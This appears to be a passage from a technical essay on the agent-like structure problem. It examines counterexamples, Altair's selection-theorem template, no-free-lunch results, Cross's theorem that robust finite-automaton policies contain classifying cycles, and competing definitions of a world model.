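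Requiring robustness against persistent interference would exclude the wasp of the story. Real wasps behave much less consistently, as Keijzer (2013) shows in *The Sphex story*. Fabre himself found another colony of the same species in which wasps pulled the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham's American wasp pulled her prey straight in after the fifth displacement on one day and after the fourth on the next. On the last day of the test she went back inside seven times before doing so. In the most systematic study Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann (1985) tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up searching for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons.

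The repetition may also be useful. Brockmann thought it was an adaptive response to prey that can get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards, and Walter Teschner found that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round. Keijzer also describes research by Baerends on a related wasp that tends several nests at once. The wasp inspects each nest, and what she finds determines how much food she brings to it for the rest of that day and even the next. That makes it hard to say that such wasps carry no information about the world.

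A wasp that breaks out of the loop is not necessarily planning. *The Road to Wanting* suggests that the more flexible wasps might be following a higher-level rule about skipping steps when something goes wrong. The real *Sphex* is a poor counterexample because nobody has established that it lacks agent-like structure. The rigid wasp of the story is close to fictional, but it illustrates well why the premise should include robustness.

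### Natural selection and the robot trainer

Natural selection is harder to exclude. Flint describes a species that spreads from its original habitat and changes each environment it colonises. If the system is taken to be all the generations that underwent selection before the spread, the individual organisms are something like messages or missiles. The process is slow but robust, and it adjusts to circumstances and to opposition such as immune systems.

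Jermyn found natural selection the most confusing of Flint's examples. It has a world model of a kind, because DNA is adapted to the environment, and a planning process of a kind, though an extremely short-sighted one. Because both descriptions need caveats, Jermyn suspected that "world model" and "planning process" may not be the right concepts. Flint agreed and offered a simpler case with the same difficulty.

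In one proposed counterexample, a central computer sends out robots that follow simple policies, such as going to a place, collecting a resource and building a simple structure. None of the robots models the world or plans. Each day the computer identifies the previous day's best performers, for instance those that collected the most of the resource, and deploys more robots like them. The system can steer its surroundings robustly, but any world model or planning process it has is spread across the computer, the robots and the terrain. It also has no search process that is nearly isolated in Wentworth's sense, because the results of each day's trials keep flowing in, and a boundary that kept them inside would have to enclose the robots and much of the terrain.

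Flint then makes the system faster. The robots send back video, which the computer uses to train a model that predicts the likely outcome of a robot's policy. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy towards higher scores, then searches for policies with good predicted outcomes. This version is not a counterexample because it meets both the premise and the conclusion of the conjecture. The predictor is its world model, and the search over policies is its planning process. However, Flint arrived at this version just by speeding up a system whose structure was unclear.

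The comparison suggests a condition that limits time or the number of real trials. Suppose that one policy in a million works and that near misses don't help locate it. A computer that tests 1,000 policies a day in robots would need about 1,000 days to test a million, while an accurate predictor might score them all overnight. Some environments allow few mistakes, which is an independent reason for such a limit. Its exact level is harder to justify, because a limit strict enough to exclude natural selection could look chosen for that purpose. The limit also would not show that a separate model and search are the only fast design. Flint suspects that this separation is just the architecture human engineers have settled on, and sketches another algorithm that mixes the two.

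### Agent-like structure in the causal history

Garrabrant's repair broadens the conjecture's conclusion instead of narrowing its premise. The agent-like structure can be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever drew attention to it. The last option covers the case of a program that prints every possible lookup table. One of those tables will behave like an agent even though no planner computed it, but finding it among the rest may take a planner.

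Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, had made a similar argument about consciousness. Yudkowsky asks where something as improbable as a table that talks exactly like a human came from. If someone computed it from a description of a brain, the table is like a mobile phone that relays another person's speech. If someone generated vast numbers of random tables and picked this one, the mind lies in whatever picked it. If a philosopher stipulates that a random draw produced it, the improbability comes from the philosopher. Yudkowsky concedes that a table produced by pure chance would not be conscious, and Garrabrant's version likewise has to treat lucky accidents as negligible rather than impossible.

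This repair covers the exploit, which a programmer wrote, and the bomb, which physicists and engineers designed. It does not cover a black hole formed from a collapsing star. Evolution alone produced the wasp and the natural pathogen, so the repair covers them only if evolution counts as agent-like. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution, but suspected that it cannot get much beyond *Sphex*-like behaviour unless it produces something that itself optimises. However, if a world model can be any store of information about the environment, and search can be any process that favours some outcomes over others, then almost anything that reliably hits a narrow target will count as agent-like.

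The wider conclusion is least informative about artefacts. Every machine that people build has people in its causal history, so the conclusion is true of a toaster as well as of a robot that plans. Block argues that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though someone else designed and built it. He contrasts this with the conversation machine, whose programmers thought of every clever pun it makes.

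Block also compares the machine with a two-way radio. The person at the other end of a radio hears each question before answering, whereas the machine's programmers can affect the conversation only through what they stored beforehand. Similarly, a planner in the causal history cannot help if something unforeseen happens once the run begins. This matters because *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives prediction in untested situations as the motivation for studying structure. For a related reason, *The Road to Wanting* recommends distinguishing the level of the machine from that of its designers. Deep Blue searched the tree of chess moves, while its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion, and it would be a mistake to attribute the aims of either to the other.

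Garrabrant's version is thus a plausible claim about where competent systems come from, and it is easier to defend than Wentworth's because it asks less of the system in hand. It cannot replace a condition on the system's performance or size, and no one such condition excludes every case:

| Case | Condition it motivates | Standing of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Limited size, or a planner allowed in the causal history | The size limit is principled; causal history weakens the conclusion |
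| Black hole | Response to circumstances | Principled, but a thermostat also passes |
| Nuclear bomb | Response to circumstances | Principled; unnecessary if one counts microscopic states |
| Pathogen | Strong opposing influences | Principled if the premise says what the opponent can do |
| Stored exploit | Robustness to patches, or causal history | Robustness is principled; improbability alone fails |
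| *Sphex* wasp | Robustness to interference | Principled, but real wasps vary and may have the structure |
| Natural selection | Limited time or trials, or a definition that includes evolution | Either could be made to fit |
| Robot trainer, evolutionary version | Limited time or trials | Reasonable where mistakes are costly, but the level is hard to justify |
| Robot trainer, with learned predictor | None, since it has a model and a search process | Not a counterexample |

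## Requirements on system size and variety of environments

Limiting a system's size and varying its environments both make it harder for the system to rely on a lookup table, but a theorem must specify how small the system is and how varied the environments are. Altair's 2024 template includes both quantities, so it is useful for examining the effects of these conditions.

### Altair's template

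The template begins with a policy and an environment that take turns. The environment has a state from a set $S$, and the policy has a memory state from a set $M$. At each step the environment emits an observation, which the policy uses to update its memory and choose an action. The action helps determine the environment's next state. For simplicity, observations and actions are single bits.

All the environments in the class share the set $S$, so results are comparable across environments. The policies also form a class, and each must be a program or some other description of a mechanism, because a bare function from histories to actions has no structure to measure. Altair runs each policy in every environment for $t$ steps and summarises its results in a single number, $\text{perf}(\pi, t)$. He leaves the formula open but considers expected utility the most natural choice.

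The next step is to discard policies that perform badly or are too long. Altair first sets a minimum score, but a run of fixed length has only finitely many possible scores, so raising the minimum forever would eventually exclude every policy. The template therefore switches to $\delta$, the gap from ideal performance. If $\text{perf}^*(t)$ is the ideal score and $n$ is the length limit in bits, the remaining policies are

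$$\text{POL}(t, \delta, n) = \{\, \pi : \text{perf}^*(t) - \text{perf}(\pi, t) \le \delta, \ \text{len}(\pi) \le n \,\}.$$

Finally, each policy has a degree of agent structure, $\text{struct}(\pi)$, between 0 and 1. An ideal agent scores 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0, but the template does not define the scores in between, which is a hard problem in itself. Altair wants a function $\varepsilon$ such that every policy in $\text{POL}(t, \delta, n)$ satisfies

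$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon(t, \delta, n).$$

Anyone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then work out the least agent structure it must have. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ everywhere would satisfy the inequality but tell us nothing, so Altair also wants $\varepsilon$ to vanish for every $n$ as runs get longer and performance approaches the ideal:

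$$\lim_{t \to \infty,\ \delta \to 0} \varepsilon(t, \delta, n) = 0.$$

Altair's post has $\delta$ going to infinity, but this looks like a slip, since a larger gap permits worse policies. The post also allows for weaker results in which only one of the two quantities goes to its limit.

### How length excludes tables

With binary observations there are $2^k$ possible histories of length $k$. A complete table for 30 steps therefore needs

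$$\sum_{k=1}^{30} 2^k = 2^{31} - 2 = 2{,}147{,}483{,}646$$

rows. If the rows are in a fixed order and each holds only a one-bit action, the table takes up about 268 megabytes, and every further step doubles it. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, cites an estimate that the universe contains no more than $10^{90}$ bits. The delivery robot's table would exceed that in just under five minutes, even if each observation were a single bit. A similar count applies to ordinary arithmetic. *when does external behaviour imply interal structure*, a post from the same project as Altair's template, considers a policy that must add two numbers of up to ten digits. A table for this needs $10^{20}$ entries, while the method taught in school fits in a few lines of code.

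However, a table needs rows only for histories that can occur. If the policy and the environments are deterministic, each environment produces a single history for a given policy. A class of 1,000 such environments then requires at most 30,000 rows for 30 steps, or about a million bits. A length limit excludes tables only if the environments can produce more histories than a policy of that length can store, so the conditions on size and variety depend on each other.

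Compression can also make tables surprisingly short. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood derives a lower bound on the length of a table with $C$ entries, counting both inputs and outputs. If entry $i$ appears $c_i$ times, the best code gives it $\log_2(C/c_i)$ bits. For 100 inputs and 100 outputs, all different, the total is $200 \log_2 200$, or about 1,529 bits, even if each string is a billion bits long. The bound leaves out the decoding program, which could be enormous. To be sure that a million-bit program is not a table, a tester would need about 31,400 pairs in which every string is different.

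Even so, very few tables have short equivalents. There are $2^{2{,}147{,}483{,}646}$ ways to fill in the table for 30 steps, but fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits. A short policy that performs well must use some regularity in what good performance requires. Altair proposes that the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the policy. That structure need not be agent-like, since an addition routine compresses a huge table without being an agent.

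The limit must not be too low either, since, as Altair notes, a ten-line Python program can only do so much. If $n$ is smaller than the length of the shortest agent, then either nothing passes and the inequality holds trivially, or something that isn't a full agent passes. Altair therefore requires $n$ to be large enough to admit at least one agent. Suppose the shortest agent takes 10 million bits and a complete table takes one bit per row. The table is then shorter than the agent for runs of up to 22 steps, so a length limit can admit the agent and exclude the table only if runs last at least 23 steps.

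### What the limit would require

Suppose that each program's gap from ideal performance converges as $t$ grows. For a fixed $n$ there are only finitely many programs, so the nonzero limits have a smallest value. Once $\delta$ is below that value and $t$ is large enough, only programs whose gap converges to zero can pass. Since $\text{struct}(\pi)$ is a fixed number for each program, $\varepsilon$ can go to zero only if $\text{struct}(\pi) = 1$ for all of these remaining programs.

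So in the limit, the claim is that every asymptotically ideal program of at most $n$ bits is fully agent-structured. Altair wants this to hold for every $n$, so the claim covers programs of any finite length. The length bound affects how long a run must be before $\varepsilon$ becomes small, but not which programs the claim ultimately covers. A single exception would refute this claim, which makes it much stronger than Kwa's version, where agent-like structure only has to be very likely.

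One possible exception is an ideal agent padded with a million bits of code that never runs. It would refute the claim if the degree of structure were the share of the code that does modelling and planning, but not if the measure ignored unused code. A harder case is an agent that reads its first 1,000 moves from a fixed table and then begins to plan. If performance is a long-run average and the early moves do no lasting damage, this program is also asymptotically ideal, even though it does no planning during those steps.

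Alex Flint's comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describe a way to rearrange an agent that first fits a world model by gradient descent, which improves something through many small adjustments, and then improves a plan in the same way. The rearranged agent starts with some plan. It then repeatedly samples several world models, scores each one on the modelling objective, and adjusts the plan slightly for each model, giving more weight to models that score well. Flint argues that this should converge to the same plan, though it will generally need more computation. The computer's memory never holds a best model or a distribution over models.

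Wentworth's definition requires a nearly isolated world model, so the rearranged agent should score below 1. It need not be much longer than the original, so a bound on length would not reliably exclude it. Another commenter, Q Home, asked whether finding the good models still requires modelling that is independent of planning. That is a fair question, and gradient descent can settle on a plan that is only locally best, so convergence is not guaranteed in every problem. But if Flint's construction works in one suitable environment class, the limit fails for that class under Wentworth's definition.

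One way to repair the claim is for the measure of structure to give the maximum score to any rearrangement of an agent, although it would then need some way to identify one. Another is for the template to penalise computation, which a length limit does not restrict. Flint said it would be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version must separate modelling from planning.

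A third repair replaces "every program" with "most programs". If programs can be padded with unused bits up to the limit of $n$ bits, a program of $\ell$ bits has about $2^{n-\ell}$ padded versions. A rearranged agent 20 bits longer than the ordinary one would have about a million times fewer versions. This repair works only if the separated design is also the shortest, because a shorter rearranged agent would have more padded versions than the ordinary one.

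### Environment classes that are too narrow

The wall-following robot succeeds in infinitely many buildings without planning, so the number of environments in a class is a poor measure of the class's variety. Wall-following works because all the walls of a maze without loops are connected, so the robot traces the whole outline and passes along each corridor at most twice.

Adding loops defeats this policy. If a block of offices stands apart from the outer walls and the robot starts with its hand on that block, it will circle it forever. *Graph Exploration* (Devismes, Dieudonné and Labourel, 2024) reviews what is known about more capable explorers. Budach showed that no finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can explore every maze. According to *Patrolling Grids with a Bit of Memory* (2023), Kilibarda found that any automaton that walks a rectangular labyrinth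 reduces to one that follows the left-hand or right-hand wall.

*Tree exploration in dual-memory model* (2021) reports that for any explorer with $k$ internal states, there is a network of at most $k + 1$ identical-looking junctions that it cannot fully explore. A robot with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states, so there is a building with at most 1,025 such junctions that it cannot fully explore.

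Yet a successful explorer may need little memory. Devismes and colleagues report that memory proportional to $\log n$ is both necessary and sufficient to explore every network of up to $n$ junctions (here $n$ is the number of junctions, not the length limit). For a million junctions, this is some multiple of 20 bits, whereas a map that lists three neighbours for each junction takes about 60 million bits. The explorer follows a sequence of turns that is certain to visit every junction in any network of that size, and it can compute the sequence as it goes, so it needs no map. A random walk also works with high probability.

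This result separates program length from memory. A short program can explore ever larger buildings if its memory is allowed to grow, and Altair's length limit applies only to the program. How much memory a policy needs also depends on what varies between environments. In another example from *when does external behaviour imply interal structure*, a policy has to bring a number to a target by pressing one of two buttons, but which button raises the number differs between environments. The policy needs one bit of memory to record which button does what, and after that it can react to the current number alone. The variety of goals matters too, since a policy can be optimal at goals that take only one step without containing a world model.

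A map is more useful when the performance measure rewards speed. The number of moves allowed by the general guarantee for a random walk grows faster than the cube of the number of junctions. With the best known method, an explorer that recognises places and has unlimited memory can cross every corridor while wasting at most a number of moves proportional to the number of junctions. These figures describe particular methods, so they do not prove that every fast explorer has a map, but they suggest that a theorem about mazes would have to limit time as well as require variety.

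### Environment classes with no regularity

Making the class as broad as possible creates the opposite problem. The no free lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, applies to searching for the highest value of an unknown function without checking any point twice. If all possible functions are equally likely, every search method performs equally well on average. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* explains why with a function whose values come from rolls of a die, so learning some of the values gives no information about the rest.

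*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) reports that all search orders perform equally well on average exactly when rearranging a function's values among its inputs never changes the function's probability. For example, if a parcel is equally likely to be in any of 100 rooms, a searcher will open 50.5 rooms on average, whatever order it chooses. If the parcel is usually near the entrance, some orders will find it sooner on average than others.

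Hibbard proved a similar result for policies that interact with an environment. The environments in the proof have finitely many states, never return to an earlier state and give a reward at each step. Environments with the same number of states have equal weight. Each environment belongs to a group of copies that differ only in the reward for a particular action in a particular state. The policy can be in that state only once, so it behaves identically in all the copies until then and collects each possible reward in one of them. Applying this to every state and action shows that every policy's score is the average of the possible rewards.

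The agent-like structure conjecture is false for Hibbard's class if ideal performance means the best average that any policy can achieve. Every policy in the class is then ideal, including one that always does the same thing, so Altair's limit would require all of them to be agents.

Equal weights are hard to justify, however. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) calls the uniform prior behind the strongest version of the theorem "unmotivated". A weaker theorem shows, without that prior, that every learning algorithm fails at some task that another can learn. An agent's prediction methods therefore have to suit its environments, and a selection theorem has to assume something about what those environments have in common.

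Simplicity alone may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues show that giving simpler functions more weight makes some search methods better than others. But the average number of checks needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the size of the search space, because some simple problems are hard. For example, specifying which of a million rooms contains a parcel takes only about 20 bits, but finding the parcel without clues takes half a million attempts on average. Everitt and colleagues stress that the constant of proportionality may be tiny, so good methods could still have a large advantage in practice. They conclude that another criterion is needed to describe which functions are easy to search.

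### Physically realistic restrictions

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth looks to physics for the missing regularities, such as a finite speed of information and uniform laws. Such restrictions can make a system's law much shorter to specify. For example, in a ring of 300 light switches, each of which may change once a second, specifying an arbitrary law means listing what follows each of the $2^{300}$ joint settings. If information can travel only one place per second, each switch's next setting depends only on its own setting and those of its two neighbours. That leaves eight cases per switch, or 2,400 bits for the ring. If every switch also obeys the same law, 8 bits are enough.

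A policy could learn this law by watching until all eight cases had occurred, then use it to predict the entire ring. An arbitrary law would usually have no description much shorter than the full list, so a length limit would exclude policies with an accurate world model along with the lookup tables. Realistic restrictions therefore both rule out awkward examples and supply regularity, without which there may be no compact agent.

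Hibbard also wants environments that resemble the physical world, but proposes writing them as short programs with numerical variables in an ordinary programming language. Small changes in an action would then usually cause small changes in the result, so a policy could predict results from similar past cases. This is easier to use in a test than a list of physical principles, though the programming language influences which environments are common.

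A policy can succeed through a trick even in a physically realistic environment. For example, wall-following works in a real building whose floor plan has no loops, because the walls are continuous. Environments in a suitable class would share the same laws but differ in ways that a policy has to discover during the run, such as layouts and locked doors. The task also needs to be hard enough. Altair points out that if the measure is very easy, a policy might achieve the maximum by getting its first few actions right, whereas if it is very hard, only the most agentic policies might have a chance. A very hard measure makes a theorem easier to prove but less relevant to ordinary systems.

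### Limiting length or enlarging the class

Altair's two ways of excluding tables, a length limit and a larger environment class, both ensure that there are more situations than a table can have rows. The length limit suits questions about a particular system. An engineer can read the size of a trained network from its file and compare it with the number of different situations in a test. But the engineer also needs a rough idea of how long the shortest agent would be, which nobody knows for most real tasks. Program length also depends on the language used.

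A growing environment class removes the need to choose a number of bits, because any finite table will eventually lack a row for some situation in the class. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* uses this approach for policies modelled as finite automata. However, the result only concerns performance as the class grows without end, so it can't establish whether a policy that has passed 200 tests is a table.

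Both conditions can still admit programs that rely on tables. Harwood describes a program that finds a number's remainder after division by 10, then looks up the square of that remainder in a short table. Harwood counts this as computing the function, because the first step captures something important about it. A commenter suggested a more troublesome case, in which a program goes back to the start of its limited table whenever an input is past the end, so it always has an answer. In a tower of identical floors, a robot could do this by storing the moves for one floor and reusing them on the others. The program would stay short and keep working however many floors the builders added, unless the new floors had different layouts.

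## A theorem about robust policies modelled as finite automata

Winter Cross used a growing environment class to prove a small theorem that derives a fact about a policy's mechanism from its behaviour. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, from a 2026 Dovetail research fellowship, assumes that the policy is a finite automaton. If the policy's performance grows fast enough as the environment gets larger, the automaton must contain certain loops.

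### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton is a device with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Only the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic* (Straubing and Weil, 2010) gives the example of a coffee machine with six states, one for each sum it may have received, from 0 to 25 cents in steps of five.

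Textbook automata accept or reject a string. A policy must choose among several actions, so Cross attaches an action to every state and calls the device a deterministic finite classifier. Its output is the action attached to the state it is in when the string ends. *Minimality of Random Moore Automata under Prefix-Dependent Congruences* (2026) uses the more common name, Moore automaton.

For a small example, take a building in which every floor has a west room and an east room with a door between them. A robot can move east or west, and it stays where it is if it meets a wall. It cannot change floors. Its task is to leave the room where it starts and then come back. The input string gives the floor number in binary, followed by a letter for each room observed so far, so 11we means that the robot started in the west room on floor 3 and is now in the east room. Two states are enough:

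| State | Action | Next state after w | Next state after e | Next state after 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | go east | A | B | A |
| B | go west | A | B | B |

On the string 11we, the automaton stays in A until it reads the e, which moves it to B. Its action is then to go west, which returns the robot to its starting room.

### Robustness as growth in performance

Cross's environment is a sequence $E_1, E_2, E_3, \dots$ of finite controlled Markov processes, which have states, actions and fixed transition probabilities but no reward. Each process contains all the states and transitions of the previous one. The new states form a layer around the old ones, and no action leads from an old state to a new one. In the example, $E_k$ is the building with $k$ floors.

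Each environment has a finite set of goals, which includes the goals of the smaller environments. The only other requirement is that a policy has a well-defined probability of achieving each goal from each starting state. A goal $g$ and a starting state $s$ together make up the initial conditions of a run. If $I_k$ is the set of all such pairs in $E_k$, the performance of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{Perf}_k(\pi) = \sum_{(g,s) \in I_k} P(\pi \text{ achieves } g \text{ from } s).$$

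Robustness is the rate at which this sum grows with $k$. Cross compares rates in big O notation, which ignores constant factors, so policies whose sums grow as $2k$ and $500k$ are equally robust, and a policy whose sum grows as $k^2$ is more robust than either. Policies range from the least robust, whose sums eventually stop growing, to the most robust, whose sums grow as fast as the number of initial conditions, as they would for a policy that always succeeds.

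Cross's definition of robustness is coarse because it ignores constant factors. Suppose a robot that always goes north succeeds from 1 per cent of the initial conditions in every building. A perfect policy does a hundred times better, but by this definition it is no more robust. The two-room task avoids this problem because a robot that only goes one way can never complete the round trip.

### The theorem and its proof

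The simplest policy in the proof is a default policy $\pi_d$, which takes the same action $d$ whatever the input. A lookup table policy has a finite table of inputs and actions, and takes a default action on any input not in the table. This finite table differs slightly from one with a row for every possible history, because Cross's setup has no limit on the number of inputs.

Under Cross's binary measure of structure, an automaton is an "atomic classifier" if it has the same behaviour as some lookup table policy, and is structured otherwise. A typical atomic classifier is a tree that branches at each symbol, so that every string in the table leads to its own end state, with one further state that catches all longer strings. Such an automaton need not use any similarity between inputs, such as two strings both containing 101.

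The theorem is that if a deterministic finite classifier $D$ implements a policy more robust than every default policy, then $D$ is not an atomic classifier and contains at least two "classifying" cycles. A classifying cycle is a loop that sends infinitely many strings to one action and infinitely many to another.

The first half of the proof puts a ceiling on lookup tables. Let $\pi$ be a lookup table policy with default action $d$, and let $C$ be the set of initial conditions that appear anywhere in its table. Every input includes the initial conditions of its run, and these do not change as the run goes on. If a run starts from initial conditions outside $C$, none of its inputs is ever in the table, so $\pi$ takes the action $d$ at every step. Each of the other runs adds at most 1 to the total. Therefore

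$$\text{Perf}_k(\pi) \le |C| + \text{Perf}_k(\pi_d).$$

The number $|C|$ does not depend on $k$, so the table is no more robust than its default action. (If the default action never succeeds, the ceiling is the constant $|C|$, which has the worst possible robustness.) Therefore, no lookup table policy is more robust than every default policy.

The second half turns this into a fact about $D$. If all but finitely many inputs led to the same action, the policy would be a lookup table with that action as its default. Since it isn't one, there are at least two actions, $a$ and $b$, that infinitely many inputs each lead to. We can turn a copy of $D$ into an ordinary finite automaton that accepts exactly the strings that end in a state with action $a$. It accepts infinitely many strings, including some longer than its number of states. While reading such a string, it must return to a state it has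 already visited, and the symbols between the two visits form a loop that it can repeat any number of times or skip. Straubing and Weil prove this standard fact, the pumping lemma, in the same way. A second copy, for $b$, gives the other loop.

The proof uses finiteness three times. The table has finitely many rows; otherwise $|C|$ could grow with the environment. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many inputs cannot be spread so thinly that only one action gets infinitely many of them. There are also finitely many states, which forces the loops. The first half of the proof needs only the finite table, so the ceiling applies to lookup table policies whatever their implementation.

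In the two-room building, a table with "go east" as its default needs two rows per floor, one for each starting room, to tell the robot when to go west. With 20 rows it can cover the first ten floors. On the eleventh floor the robot goes east until it meets the wall and stays there. There are two starting rooms on each floor and only one goal, so performance is simply the number of rooms from which the robot succeeds:

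| Floors | Always go east | Table with 20 rows | Two-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |

The table is as good as the automaton up to the tenth floor and then stops improving.

### One minimal automaton for each behaviour

Finite automata are a convenient place to start because their behaviour determines much about their states. Call two input strings $u$ and $v$ equivalent for a behaviour $f$ if $f(uw) = f(vw)$ for every continuation $w$, including the empty one. An automaton with behaviour $f$ need not distinguish between equivalent strings. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, such a finite automaton exists exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes. An automaton with one state for each class then has the fewest states possible, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

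Once states that no input can reach are removed, every other automaton with the same behaviour maps onto this minimal one. If two strings lead to the same state, any further input produces the same outputs after either string, so the two strings belong to the same class. The map sends each state to the class of the strings that lead to it, and it preserves the starting state, the transitions and the outputs. Straubing and Weil prove this for automata that accept or reject, and *A Bialgebraic Approach to Automata and Formal Language Theory* (2008) covers automata with any set of outputs, as Cross's classifiers require.

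Straubing and Weil illustrate the idea with two automata that check whether a string of a's and b's contains aaa. One tracks the last two letters, and the other tracks the length of the current run of a's. The first ends in different states after bab and abb, although both strings get the same answer whatever letters follow. The second needs only four states and is minimal.

This gives a lower limit on memory, since a behaviour with 1,000 classes requires at least 1,000 states. It also makes comparison a finite task, because in an automaton with $N$ states, any two states that differ in behaviour respond differently to some string of at most $N - 2$ symbols. A program can therefore find all the equivalent states and merge them, whereas no program can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent.

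The two cycles in Cross's theorem can be a single loop, counted once for each action. Cross argues that they must be distinct because their states have different actions, but an automaton that switches between two states at every symbol has infinitely many inputs for both actions and only one loop. A cleaner statement is that a behaviour belongs to a lookup table policy exactly when the only cycle in its minimal automaton is at a single absorbing state, one that no input leaves. The minimal automaton of a sufficiently robust policy must then have either a second absorbing state or a loop through a state that some input can leave. Cross draws the same possibilities, and any larger automaton with the same behaviour has corresponding loops.

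None of this identifies a world model or a planner. A robot that plans with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton, though an enormous one, with a state for every possible content of its memory. If a stored list produces the same moves on every input, the planner and the list both map onto the same minimal automaton, which keeps no trace of how their mechanisms differ.

The classes also contain only the information that matters for the policy's own actions. In the two-room example there are two classes, and neither contains information about which floor the robot is on. Recovering the states of the world in this way would require a system whose outputs are predictions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used the theorem to test such systems in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models,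 on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They then checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, and different continuations after routes to different intersections.

Nearly 100 per cent of the predicted turns were legal, and the networks usually found the shortest route. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the outputs looked little like Manhattan and included streets with physically impossible orientations. Route planning broke down when the test introduced detours. The Myhill-Nerode theorem concerns exact behaviour on every continuation, and a system can be nearly perfect at predicting single steps without coming close to matching the correct behaviour on every continuation. In another example from Vafa and colleagues, a model picks columns at random in a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows.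 It makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions but contains no information about the board.

### How far this is from agent-like structure

A simple reflex is enough to satisfy Cross's theorem. The two-state robot responds only to the room it is in, without predicting the result of a move or comparing plans, yet it is more robust than any default policy and has the required loops. Loops do not indicate competence either, since a robot that alternates between two moves regardless of its surroundings also has them. Cross suggests that the loops of a robust policy exploit a useful pattern in how its actions relate to its goals, which "points vaguely in the direction of agent structure". However, the evidence for such a pattern is the policy's robustness, and the loops add little to that evidence.

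The theorem also allows the planning to happen outside the automaton. The automaton reads each history and goal as a string, and Cross requires only that different inputs get different strings. An encoding could therefore begin every string with the best action for that situation and follow it with an ordinary description. An automaton that read the first symbol and moved to an absorbing state with that action would perform optimally in every environment. It would satisfy the theorem, because it has several absorbing states, but all the planning would be in the encoding. A stronger theorem would have to fix a plain encoding in advance, such as one that lists the observations in order.

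Fixed memory is a more serious limitation. A full map of an unpredictable layout takes more memory in a larger building, so no single finite automaton can store one for every environment if their size is unbounded. The fixed-memory assumption makes the proof easy, but in the limit it excludes some of the policies most relevant to the conjecture.

*realizability for finite state reactive agents*, another post from Dovetail's fellowship, uses a version of the Myhill-Nerode theorem to determine which behaviours a finite-state agent can have. For example, an agent needs unlimited memory to output 1 exactly when the number of 1s it has seen is a perfect square. A commenter pointed out that such an agent might use its surroundings as a tape, as a Turing machine does. The reply accepted that if the environment can record the agent's actions and reveal them later, the agent and environment together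 can do things the agent could not do alone. A robot with chalk, for instance, could mark the doors it had tried. Part of any map it had would then be outside the robot, and a theorem about the robot's internal states would miss that part.

Cross reports that a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack of symbols to the finite states, and proposes deterministic Turing machines as a next step. No such extension seems to have appeared yet. The theorem also holds if the environment stays the same while the set of goals grows. It holds for disjoint environments too, with a slightly different proof.

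These extensions are easy because the proof does not use how actions change the world. The ceiling on lookup tables would be the same with different transition probabilities, provided that the default policies still did badly, so the conclusion cannot contain any information about those probabilities, which a world model would need. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair hopes that theorems of this kind will eventually single out the right definition of agent-like structure, much as Shannon's axioms singled out a definition of information. Cross has a similar aim and suggests stronger assumptions about the environment, chosen so that a robust policy would need parts that act like a world model, a search process or a representation of values.

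## Definitions of a world model and the older theorems about regulators

Cross's theorem leaves out how actions change the world. Alignment researchers started from several older theorems that connect successful control with information about the thing being controlled. Whether these theorems prove that a competent system contains a world model depends on the definition of "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", because people apply it to predictors, video generators and simulators, and even to policies that contain a model only implicitly.

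### Four definitions

The weakest definition requires only statistical dependence. If $M$ is the content of some part of a system and $E$ is a feature of its environment, $M$ is a model of $E$ whenever their mutual information $I(M;E)$ is above zero, meaning that learning $M$ reduces uncertainty about $E$. Under this definition, the wetness of a doormat is a model of the weather, since it gives information about whether it has rained.

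A stricter definition requires the system's memory to represent the current state, or a feature of it, in a way that is reasonably simple to read. Without the simplicity requirement, a raw log of sensor readings would qualify, because it determines everything the sensors have revealed.

A system could represent where every parcel is now and still have no information about what its own motors do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, therefore use the term for a predictor of what follows each action. If $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$, a world model is any estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with bounded error:

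$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon.$$

Wentworth's definition also requires the model to be a nearly isolated subsystem that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. If the queries have the form "what happens if I go east?", such a subsystem is also a predictor. But a system could have all the information a predictor needs without keeping it in one such subsystem.

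| | Thermostat | Printed floor plan | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation of the current state | Yes, of one temperature | No | Only through the current row |
| Predictor of what follows each action | No | Yes, with a reader | No, though an outsider may recover one |
| Subsystem that answers queries | No | No | No |

The metal strips in a simple thermostat bend with the temperature, so they represent one feature of the room, but they contain no prediction about the heater. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room.

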